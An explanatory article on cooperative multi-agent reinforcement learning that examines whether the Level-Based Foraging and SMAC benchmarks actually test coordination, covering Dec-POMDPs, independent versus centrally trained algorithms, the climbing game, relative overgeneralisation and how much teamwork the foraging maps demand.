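# Do multi-agent benchmarks such as Level-Based Foraging and SMAC test coordination?

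## What do Level-Based Foraging and SMAC ask of agents, and how are agents trained on them?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and changes its behaviour in response to the reward that follows. The field is motivated by teams of robots, drones or self-driving cars, which share a goal but often lack a connection fast enough for a single controller to direct them all. Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed score. Two of the most common are Level-Based Foraging (LBF), in which agents walk around a small grid and collect food, and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent commands one unit in a battle.

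The designers of both benchmarks meant them to test coordination. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, gave "Coordination" as the main difficulty of LBF. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, wrote that their battles "aim to evaluate how well independent agents are able to learn coordination". Yet agents that learn separately often score as well on these tasks as agents that share information during training, and a team can win some SMAC battles without observing the battlefield. Whether a high score is evidence of coordination depends on what the rules reward, what each agent can see, and what each training method lets it learn from.

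### The formal model

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a tuple (an ordered list) of nine components. For example, two agents might forage on an 8-by-8 grid with two pieces of food, where each agent sees only what lies within two squares of it.

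- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, here two.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the grid at one moment: the position and level of both agents and of any food still there. A starting distribution, $b_0$, scatters them at random.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A forager has six: stay put, move in one of four directions, or try to load food. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is one choice from each agent, so there are 36.
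- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. An agent that chooses north moves one square north.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team. In foraging it is zero except at a step where agents succeed in loading food.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive. A forager gets a list of triples (horizontal position, vertical position, level), one for each piece of food and each agent. The triple (−1, −1, 0) stands in for anything out of sight.
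- $O$ gives the probability of each joint observation. In this example its work is to hide whatever is more than two squares away.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. The default in *lb-foraging*, the game's public code repository, is 50.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, which makes quick collection worth more than slow.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because the current observation may leave out something the agent saw earlier, such as food it walked past. Amato points out that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do just as well in some simpler tasks.

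Splitting the decision among agents with different views makes the problem much harder in the worst case. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then in a three-step episode each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, which allows 2⁷ = 128 local policies and 16,384 joint ones. A fourth step raises the joint count past a billion. The difficulty largely disappears if every agent sees the whole state, because a single-agent method can then compute the best joint action in each state, and each agent can look up its own part. Several of the standard LBF maps are fully observable, so the "partially observable" in Dec-POMDP does not apply to them.

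### Level-Based Foraging

Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy introduced the foraging game in 2013, and Papoudakis and colleagues published the open-source version that made it a common benchmark. Agents and food appear at random places on a square grid, and each has a level, which is a small whole number. To collect food, an agent must stand next to it and choose the load action. Loading succeeds if the combined level of the agents loading that food at that step is at least the food's level. A level-2 agent can therefore collect level-2 food alone but needs a partner loading at the same step to collect level-3 food.

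When food is collected, agent $i$ earns

$$r^i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{(\text{sum of all food levels}) \times (\text{sum of loading agents' levels})}.$$

On a grid with one piece of food at level 3 and one at level 2, agents of levels 1 and 2 earn 0.2 and 0.4 if they load the first piece together. If the stronger agent then loads the second piece alone, it earns another 0.4, bringing the episode's total to 1. This original form of the game mixes cooperation with competition, since an agent may prefer food it doesn't have to share. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, with two players competing for five pieces of food on a 9-by-9 grid. The cooperative benchmark removes the conflict by giving every agent the same reward, and a score of 1 means the team cleared the grid.

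The name of a map is its specification. In 8x8-2p-2f-c, the grid is 8 by 8, there are two players and two pieces of food, and the final "c" marks the cooperative variant. In that variant the level of every piece of food equals the sum of all the agents' levels, as *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, so nobody can load anything unless everyone loads it together. Without the "c", a lone agent may be strong enough for some of the food. A further flag, "2s", limits sight to two squares in each direction, a 5-by-5 window; without it, agents see the entire grid. Papoudakis and colleagues chose seven maps:

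| Map | Sight | Must all agents load together? |
|---|---|---|
| 8x8-2p-2f-c | whole grid | yes |
| 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c | two squares | yes |
| 10x10-3p-3f | whole grid | no |
| 10x10-3p-3f-2s | two squares | no |
| 15x15-3p-5f | whole grid | no |
| 15x15-4p-3f | whole grid | no |
| 15x15-4p-5f | whole grid | no |

Four of the seven neither hide anything nor force the whole team to act together.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

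SMAC uses the engine of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players normally gather resources, build armies and fight. Samvelyan and colleagues kept only micromanagement, the fine control of individual units in combat. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. The enemy army follows the game's built-in script, which sends its units to attack at the start of every episode. An episode ends when one side has no units left or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a loss.

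Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a distance of nine. For each friend or enemy in that range, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. A teammate out of range looks the same as a dead one. The agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, but it can shoot only to a distance of six, so it must move closer to attack enemies beyond that. Samvelyan and colleagues also disabled the automatic response that makes idle StarCraft units shoot back when attacked, so agents have to learn to do this themselves.

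SMAC's main metric is the win rate, the share of test battles that the team wins. Wins are too rare early in training to learn from on their own, so the default reward also gives points for damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. The total is rescaled to a maximum of about 20, and all agents receive the same reward.

Two techniques matter on many of the maps. The first is focus fire, in which units concentrate on one enemy until it dies and then turn to the next. Suppose two friendly units fight two enemies, each enemy has four points of health, and every unit deals one point of damage per step. If each friendly unit picks its own target, both enemies survive for four steps and deal eight points of damage. If both friendly units shoot the same target, the first enemy dies after two steps and the second after four, and together they deal only six. Focus fire can also go too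 far and become overkill, where several units shoot an enemy that one shot would have finished. To avoid overkill, a unit has to guess well what its teammates will do in the same step.

The other technique is kiting, in which a unit with a long-range weapon repeatedly backs away from a short-range attacker and turns to shoot, so that the pursuer takes damage without dealing much. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, must kite five Zealots, which fight at close quarters, for at least 100 steps. Because a unit can in principle kite by itself, kiting is a weaker sign of teamwork than focus fire, however hard it is to learn.

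SMAC's current list has 14 maps, most of them named after the units in the armies, with "m" for Marines, "s" for Stalkers, "z" for Zealots, "zg" for Zerglings and "h" for Hydralisks. Samvelyan and colleagues divide the maps into three groups. Symmetric maps pit identical armies against each other, and asymmetric maps give the enemy extra units. Micro-trick maps require one specific manoeuvre. On corridor, for example, six Zealots must block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. The mix of unit types in the armies also varies roughly by group.

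| Armies | Maps |
|---|---|
| Identical on both sides | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Same unit types, more on the enemy side | 5m_vs_6m, 10m_vs_11m, 27m_vs_30m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MMM2 |
| Different unit types | 2s_vs_1sc, 3s_vs_5z, 6h_vs_8z, 2c_vs_64zg, corridor |

Papers more often sort the maps into Easy, Hard and Super Hard. These labels reflect how well the algorithms of 2019 performed, and they are now out of date. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) reported a median win rate of at least 84% on every map for one version of their method. The labels also don't measure coordination, since a map can be hard because winning takes a long sequence of precise moves, or because random exploration almost never finds a win. Each map fixes the number, type and starting position of its units, and a later version, SMACv2, was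 designed to make these conditions less predictable.

### Three ways to train a team

Training methods differ in what information is available, and they differ separately for the learning phase and for play.

| Way of training | Available while learning | Available to an agent while acting | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | that agent's own observations and actions, and the team reward | its own observations and actions | IQL, IA2C, IPPO |
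| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | all agents' observations and actions, and often the full state | its own observations and actions | MAA2C, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX |
| Fully centralised control | all agents' observations and actions | one controller sees everything and picks every action | AlphaStar |

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the full game of StarCraft II, is the best-known case of the third kind. It commands all its units from one network, which SMAC's rules forbid. Fully centralised control turns the team into a single agent with an enormous set of actions. On 5m_vs_6m, each of the five Marines has 12 actions (four moves, stop, a no-op for dead units, and six possible targets), which makes 12⁵, or 248,832, joint actions. On 27m_vs_30m, the same calculation gives about 10⁴². CTDE is a compromise that uses the simulator's privileged information during training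 but produces agents that can act without it. Agents from the first two rows of the table face the same conditions at test time, so researchers use the difference between their scores to measure how much sharing information during training helps.

### The algorithms

Independent Q-learning (IQL) is the simplest. Each agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the future reward it can expect if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target $y$, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

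$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b), \qquad Q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i, a_i) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \alpha\, y$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, $h_i'$ is the history one step later, and $b$ runs over the actions the agent could take at that step. No term refers to another agent, although the reward $r$ depends on every agent's action. Modern versions replace the table of estimates with a neural network and train it on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. This makes IQL off-policy, meaning that it learns from old behaviour as well as current behaviour.

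Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) gives each agent an actor, which assigns probabilities to actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward from that agent's own observations. The advantage $A$ is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but within a limit. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, have each agent maximise

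$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid z)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(u \mid z)},$$

where $\rho$ compares the new probability of action $u$ under observation $z$ with the old one. With their setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.5 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6, or, if it turned out badly, once it drops below 0.4. IPPO is on-policy: it updates several times on fresh experience and then throws that experience away. Its older relative IA2C has the same actor and critic without the clipping, and updates once per batch. On-policy methods need more data, so Papoudakis and colleagues gave them ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, 20 million against two million on LBF.

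Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs from IPPO only in its critic, which receives information about the whole state or all agents' observations, while each actor still sees only its own observation. The critic is used only during training, so the agents can still act separately afterwards. MAA2C modifies IA2C in the same way. If each agent's observation already contains the full state, the centralised critic gets no extra information and the centralised and independent algorithms are equivalent, as Yu and colleagues noted for the football game among their benchmarks. The centralised critic also gets no extra information on any LBF map without the "2s" flag.

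Value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX extend Q-learning in a different direction. Both learn a joint value $Q_{tot}$ for the team's combined action, but build it from one value per agent, so that each agent can act on its own part. VDN adds the individual values up. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that a plain sum is stricter than necessary. It is enough that raising any agent's value never lowers the joint value:

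$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

The action that looks best to each agent is then also its part of the best joint action. QMIX enforces this condition with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks compute those weights from the full state. Because of this condition, QMIX cannot exactly represent a situation in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. For example, suppose two foragers must each commit to one of two pieces of food and earn something only if they choose the same one. Neither choice is better by itself, and no monotonic combination of separate values fits the payoffs. It is still unclear whether the restriction does much harm in practice. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes it from QMIX, on the hypothesis that nearly greedy exploration will still lead to consistent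 individual and joint choices.

All these methods can be used with parameter sharing, in which all agents use and train the same network weights. Each agent's input usually includes an identity number so that agents can still behave differently. Sharing speeds up learning because one network learns from the whole team's experience. Papoudakis and colleagues found that it raised average returns in all their environments except simple matrix games, and raised them more where rewards were sparse. It also makes the first two rows of the table harder to distinguish, because agents that train one network on their pooled experience are not strictly learning separately. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that their IPPO uses centralised training in this respect. Much of what the literature calls independent learning on SMAC is independent only in what each critic or value function takes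 as input.

### Why independent learning looked like the weaker choice

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment, so its environment changes as they learn, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose a forager has learned to walk to heavy food in the north corner and load it. Early in training, its partner wanders at random and turns up there one time in ten. Later, the partner has learned to come eight times in ten, so the same plan from the same position is worth eight times as much. The forager's earlier estimate is now wrong, even though the grid and its rules have not changed. If the partner's policy were fixed, the forager would face a single-agent problem, and Q-learning provably converges on such problems when they are fully observable. That guarantee no longer holds when all the agents learn at once, and Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions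 would restore it.

Learning alongside changing teammates is harder with a replay buffer, because the buffer holds episodes in which those teammates behaved differently. An off-policy learner such as IQL therefore trains partly on outdated behaviour. Papoudakis and colleagues expected IA2C and IPPO to be less affected, since they learn only from their teammates' current behaviour. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO's clipping also helps by limiting the drastic updates that a changing environment can cause.

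An independent learner also cannot always distinguish bad luck in the environment from a partner's random exploration, so it may give up on a good plan. In a related failure, relative overgeneralisation, agents settle for a safe joint action when the best one goes badly unless everyone joins in. A team can get stuck even when each agent's individual values are perfect. In the example of the two pieces of food, each agent may correctly value both choices equally, but those values don't determine which one they should pick together. Sharing information in training does not remove all of these difficulties, as QMIX's trouble with the same example shows.

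In a classic early experiment from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) trained simulated hunters to chase randomly moving prey on a grid. When a capture took two hunters, independent ones learned to head straight for the nearest prey, which worked only when both happened to chase the same animal. Hunters that could also sense their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to tell apart, but they soon overtook the independent hunters. Hunters that shared their sightings did better still. But when one hunter was enough for a capture, short-sighted pairs that pooled their sightings did worse in training than pairs that did not. Two hunters that shared one policy, an ancestor of parameter sharing, learned faster than independent ones but ended at the same level.

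Tan's result became a standard reference for the weakness of independent learning, but it differs somewhat from the modern comparison. The better hunters had extra information both while they learned and while they hunted, and CTDE allows it only during learning. The experiment is good evidence that hunters in a joint task need to see each other, but much weaker evidence about a centralised critic used only during training.

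The first results on SMAC seemed to confirm the expectation. Samvelyan and colleagues measured a median win rate of 10% for IQL against 97% for QMIX on 3s5z, and 0% against 69% on MMM2. IQL had a higher win rate than QMIX only on bane_vs_bane, with 99% against 85%. In the same experiments, IQL beat COMA, an on-policy method with a centralised critic, on eight of the 14 maps, lost to it on one and tied on five.

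## What does it mean for a task to require coordination?

The early SMAC results rank training methods by win rate, which doesn't show what the units had to do together to win. Researchers use "coordination" for several demands, and a task can involve one without the others. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) lists four: agents must avoid redundant work, synchronise actions that depend on each other, divide the labour, and adapt to one another. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) separately examines whether an agent needs information that only a teammate has.

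A shared reward doesn't create any of these demands by itself. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe the extreme case, in which each agent's actions and observations concern only its own part of the world and the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards. The team problem is then several separate single-agent problems. For example, two foragers in fenced-off halves of a grid, each strong enough to collect all the food on its own side, would share a score but have no need to coordinate.

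### Five demands

Most visibly, a task can require agents to act at the same moment, as two foragers must when neither can load a piece of food alone. This is easier if failed attempts aren't penalized, because the first forager to arrive can keep trying until its partner joins it. Timing matters more in combat. If two Zealots charge a group of Stalkers together, they split the enemy's fire, but if one charges early, it takes all of it.

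Agents may also have to choose the same one of several good joint plans. Two foragers have this problem when there are two equally good pieces of food, each too heavy for one forager, and so do two Marines choosing which of two identical enemies to shoot first. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that several best plans are a problem only when they are incompatible, meaning that a mixture of them earns less reward. If each piece of food were light enough for one forager, splitting up would do no harm. *ConventionPlay* (2026) isolates the incompatible case with two games, one in which two agents must pick matching actions and one in which they must meet at one of six landmarks. In some versions every landmark is equally good, so the agents only need to settle on a convention, an arbitrary agreement such as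 "always the northern one".

Dividing roles means choosing different actions instead of matching ones. If two opposite corners each hold food that one forager can collect alone, and both foragers walk to the same corner, one of them wastes the trip. In a battle, a healthy unit might stand in front and draw fire while damaged units shoot from behind. Agents can often learn fixed roles. For example, agent 1 can always go west without observing agent 2, and even agents that share one network can learn different roles if the network takes each agent's identity number as input.

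A harder demand is using information that only a teammate has. Goldman and Zilberstein's running example is a pair of robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible, each observing only its own coordinates. If every move worked, the robots could fix a meeting point beforehand and walk there. But moves sometimes fail, and a robot that has fallen behind then has information its partner could use but can't observe. The same problem arises on an LBF map with two-square sight when one forager has found the heavy food and the other hasn't.

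The last demand is adapting to what a teammate does. Suppose a Marine steps forward to draw fire whenever a wounded teammate withdraws. If the teammate always withdraws at step 12, another Marine could learn to step forward at step 12 without watching the teammate, and the battle would look the same. The two Marines behave differently only when the teammate does something unexpected, for instance because it is an unfamiliar partner. In the matching game from *ConventionPlay*, an agent sees its partner's last three actions and has to work out which convention the partner follows. Tessera and colleagues make the same distinction when they measure dependence between actions at one time step separately from the influence of one agent's past on another's later choices. Fixed roles can produce same-step dependence without any adaptation.

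### Difficulties of other kinds

Many tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. One way to separate these difficulties from those of coordination is to imagine a single controller that sees everything and moves every agent. It would still have to bring both foragers to the heavy food, so their behaviour would be coordinated, but it would never have to guess what a partner knows or intends. Any difficulty this controller still faces is not one of coordination.

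Rare rewards can make a task hard even when it doesn't require coordination. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a companion benchmark to LBF in which robots fetch shelves, the team earns nothing until a robot completes a whole delivery. A robot working alone would face the same long search. A larger grid is also harder, because an agent moving at random takes longer to find food. Having many actions slows learning too, and a single controller for the whole team is worse off than separate agents because it must choose among all the joint actions. Papoudakis and colleagues, who popularised LBF, named coordination as its main difficulty but gave "Large action space" as the main difficulty of SMAC. They therefore did not regard SMAC chiefly as a coordination test, although its designers did.

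*Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (De Kock, Pretorius and Shock, 2025) uses two games to separate search from coordination. The needle-in-a-haystack game tests exploration, since agents must find a good joint action among a great many poor ones. With five agents and eight actions each, random play would hit one particular combination once in 32,768 tries on average. Independent learners explored this game about as well as a central controller did. In the other game, which has the structure of the climbing game described next, the central controller found the best joint action and the independent learners did not. The difference is that in the needle game, once the team finds the good joint action, each agent's part in it looks better than the alternatives. In the climbing game, each agent's part in the best joint action looks bad even after the team has found it.

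### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, which Papoudakis and colleagues included among their test problems. One agent picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. The margins of the table below show each action's average payoff against a partner that chooses uniformly at random.

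| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **Row 3** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Average** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, at row 3 and column 1. But early in training both agents act more or less at random, so an independent learner's estimate of each action's value is close to the average shown in the margin. The row agent therefore comes to prefer row 1 and the column agent column 3, which together give 5.

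Suppose the agents take turns improving their own choices while the other stays put. Against column 3, the row agent can get 5, 0 or 0, so it keeps row 1. Against row 1, the column agent can get 0, 6 or 5, so it moves to column 2 and the team earns 6. Against column 2, the row agent can get 6, 7 or −30, so it moves to row 2 and the team earns 7. Against row 2, the column agent can get −30, 7 or 0, so it stays in column 2. Neither agent can now gain by changing alone, so this pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed the same path and then stayed at 7.

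The pair worth 11 is also an equilibrium, so agents that started there would have no reason to leave. Getting there from 7 is hard because both agents would have to switch at once. If the row agent tries row 3 while its partner is still in column 2, the team gets −30, and the same happens if the column agent tries column 1 alone. Suppose each agent explores on 10% of its plays, picking any of the three actions at random. When the row agent tries row 3, its partner is in column 1 on average once in 30 tries and in column 2 on 28 of them. The average payoff from row 3 is therefore about −27.6, against 5.5 for row 2. If the partner played only columns 1 and 2, it would have to play column 1 more than about 77% of the time for row 3 to become the row agent's best choice.

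More information about the partner doesn't necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which see what their partner did and keep a separate value for each pair of actions. A joint-action learner can know that row 3 with column 1 gives a reward of 11 and still choose row 2, because it expects its partner to keep choosing column 2, as it has so far, and row 2 is the best reply to that. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner settle on an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if, among other conditions, they explore less and less over time.

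### Relative overgeneralisation

This trap is a case of relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as the case in which agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the worse equilibrium does better when matched with arbitrary actions by its partner. Large penalties make it worse, but the trap doesn't depend on them. In an example of theirs no payoff is negative:

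| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Action a leads to the highest payoff but has the lowest average payoff, at 3.33, compared with 3.67 for b and 4.33 for c. Agents that judge actions by average payoff converge on c and earn 7.

Wei and Luke note that the trap needs at least three actions per agent, and suggest this may be why the small test problems of early research rarely exposed it. With two actions each and a partner that chooses evenly, both agents can prefer the safe action only if the safe pair earns a higher reward than the risky pair, and then there is no trap. A grid has many positions, so a partner moving at random is rarely in the right one. Suppose two foragers have time for one trip each. Heavy food is worth 10 if both come for it and nothing otherwise, and each can instead collect light food worth 3. If the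 partner comes for the heavy food 10% of the time and otherwise collects light food, going for the heavy food earns the team 3.7 on average and going for light food earns 5.7. The heavy food becomes the better choice only when the partner comes for it more than 30% of the time.

Larger teams add to the problem, since the best joint action may fail if any one agent deviates from it. Matignon and colleagues calculate that when each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. If each agent explores 10% of the time, at least one explores on 41% of steps in a team of five and on 94% in a team of 27.

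An obvious remedy, which works when rewards don't involve luck, is to judge an action by its best result so far instead of its average. In the climbing game, the best results are 6, 7 and 11 for the three rows and 11, 7 and 5 for the columns, so the agents would choose the actions that give 11. Wei and Luke explain that when rewards do involve luck, an agent that remembers only its best result will keep choosing a poor action that once gave a high reward by chance. Their algorithm ignores most bad results at first, while an agent's partners are still choosing poorly, and gradually moves towards averages.

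This trap also occurs outside payoff tables and Q-learning. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places two agents in a small gridworld where the best location carries a penalty of 10 if one agent slips to a neighbouring position, and finds that ordinary learners concentrate on a safer but worse location. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a cooperative example for policy gradient methods, such as IPPO. These methods adjust action probabilities in small steps towards higher reward. Each agent has one choice that matters, between a and b, and the team does better if both choose a, but agents that start close enough to both choosing b still converge on b. In this example, each agent's reward depends only on its own situation and action, and its partner affects it only by influencing where it goes next.

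Centralised training with decentralised execution doesn't remove the trap either. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how it arises in value-decomposition methods such as QMIX, which fit their values to the joint actions the agents have tried. If partners mostly explored poor actions, the data consist mostly of failures, and the method undervalues an agent's part in the best joint action just as an independent learner would. A task with this structure is therefore hard for both the independent learners and the centrally trained methods that are usually compared, though not always equally.

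### Meaningful partial observability

An agent's view can be limited without creating any need for teamwork. A forager that walked past some food and can no longer see it needs only memory. If no agent can ever discover where an enemy is, its location can't affect anyone's plan. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meaningful partial observability" for cases where one agent observes something relevant to another agent's choice, now or later, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observations. For example, one Marine might see enemies approaching from the side towards which a teammate, who can't see them, is about to retreat. Even then, the task has to vary between episodes, because if the start and course of every battle were fully predictable, an optimal team could ignore its observations and replay a memorised sequence of actions.

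This kind of hidden information makes Dec-POMDPs hard in general. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that planning for two or more agents is NEXP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

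Their proof uses a tiling puzzle that shows why the problem is hard. The environment picks two squares of a grid at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles are consistent with a single valid tiling of the grid. Because neither agent knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on an entire valid tiling beforehand, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

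*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) separates the effect of private information from that of poor vision by changing what agents see and whether they can talk:

| What the agents know | Worst-case difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| Every agent sees the full state | P-complete (polynomial time) |
| Views differ but add up to the full state; talking is free | P-complete |
| Views differ and leave gaps; talking is free | PSPACE-complete, as for one agent with a limited view |
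| Views differ and leave gaps; talking is costly or impossible | NEXP-complete |
| No agent sees anything | NP-complete |

Planning is easier for a blind team than for a team whose members each see something different, because blind agents all have the same information and so have nothing to tell each other. Five of the seven standard LBF maps belong in the first row of the table.

These results concern the worst case over all possible tasks. Tessera and colleagues stress that the results don't show any particular benchmark to be hard in practice, so we can infer little about what a task's agents must do from the fact that it is a Dec-POMDP. How hard a task is to learn is also a separate question from how hard it is to plan. The climbing game is trivial to plan, since anyone who can read the table will pick 11, and the only thing hidden from a player is the partner's simultaneous choice.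 Learners fail at it because they have to discover the payoffs while their partners are still changing.

### Coordinated behaviour and independent training

A task can require coordinated behaviour that independent learners find fairly easily. Claus and Boutilier began with a simpler game than the climbing game. Two agents each have two actions and earn 10 if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. An agent facing a random partner would value both actions at 5 and have no reason to prefer either. QMIX had the same difficulty with the two equally good pieces of food. In practice, one action earns slightly more by chance, so the agent chooses it more often, and its partner then does better by matching. Independent learners coordinated quickly, and over 100 trials they ended on each of the two matching pairs about half the time. Joint-action learners did only slightly better, even though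 they could see what their partner had chosen.

Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, call this tendency emergent coordination. Learners that never communicate can arrive at compatible behaviour because each keeps looking for its best reply to what the others are doing. They cite examples from six-legged walking robots, load balancing on networks and a box-pushing task. They also prove that Q-learners with compatible interests will play optimally together if each agent learns its own best policy, no misleading average hides the best joint action, and the agents don't have to choose between several equally good joint plans. These conditions aren't necessary, since learners can still play optimally in the matching game, which violates the last one.

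They add that agents that learn from their current behaviour, as IPPO and IA2C do, tend to drift towards good joint actions, because the experience each agent learns from improves as its partners improve. This often keeps them out of the overgeneralisation trap, but not where failed attempts at coordination are penalised. So for an independent learner, whether a foraging or combat map has such penalties matters more than whether it requires teamwork.

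Agents that train independently can still learn to coordinate. Two foragers trained with IPPO can walk to the same heavy food and load it at the same step, and their play may be indistinguishable from that of a pair trained with MAPPO. If the two methods score equally well on a map, the map may require no coordination, or it may require coordination that agents can learn separately. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about the map itself, such as whether a lone agent could collect the food or whether a unit could win without observing its teammates.

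## How much coordination do the Level-Based Foraging maps require?

The loading rule and the flags in a map's name mostly determine what a foraging team has to do together. For example, if a team has one level-1 agent and one level-2 agent, the level-2 agent can load a level-2 piece of food alone, but both agents must work together to load a level-3 piece.

| Who loads | Combined level | Level-2 food | Level-3 food |
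|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 agent alone | 1 | fails | fails |
| Level-2 agent alone | 2 | succeeds | fails |
| Both at the same step | 3 | succeeds | succeeds |

With a shared reward, the weaker agent adds nothing by helping with the level-2 food and would do better to head for the higher-level food, which needs both agents. On a map with the "c" flag, both pieces of food would be level 3.

Loading together is relatively easy to learn. Suppose both agents already stand next to the same heavy food. The team earns a reward only if both load, so loading is never worse than doing something else, whatever the partner does. An agent that knows nothing about its partner can therefore learn to keep trying. Unlike in the climbing game, agents aren't drawn to a safer action with a lower reward, because no other action next to the food earns anything. A failed attempt only uses up a step. A newer implementation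 of the game, maintained by the AI company InstaDeep, includes a setting for a penalty, but it is zero by default.

The harder decision is which food to walk to. The two cooperative maps in the standard set each have two pieces of food of the same level, so the two agents must choose the same one.

Without the "c" flag, the amount of coordination required varies between episodes. For example, on a grid with three agents of levels 1, 2 and 3 and five pieces of food, one of each level from 1 to 5, the strongest agent could collect the three lowest-level pieces alone. Those pieces make up 6 of the 15 food levels on the grid, for a score of 0.4. The level-4 piece requires the strongest agent and any partner, and the level-5 piece requires the two strongest agents. A score close to 1 on this grid would show that agents loaded food together, but no piece requires all three agents.

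### A habit that needs no model of the partner

POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, part of a library of multi-agent test problems, includes several hand-written foragers. The simplest always goes to the closest food it can see, whatever the food's level. On 8x8-2p-2f-c, two such agents will often meet by accident. If a share $p$ of the squares lies closer to the first piece of food and the rest closer to the second, two agents placed at random start out nearest to the same piece with probability

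$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is never less than a half. When that happens, both arrive, both keep loading, and the food disappears as soon as the second agent joins in. Only one piece is then left, so both walk to that one too. Neither agent has used any information about the other. In the remaining episodes each agent stands beside its own piece, loading in vain until time runs out.

A small change to the habit removes most of those failures. Another of POSGGym's foragers heads for the food closest to the centre of the visible players. If both agents see the whole grid, they calculate the same centre and pick the same food, apart from ties. Each agent uses its partner's position without predicting what the partner will do. A convention such as "the westernmost food first" would work just as well, and needs only the positions of the food.

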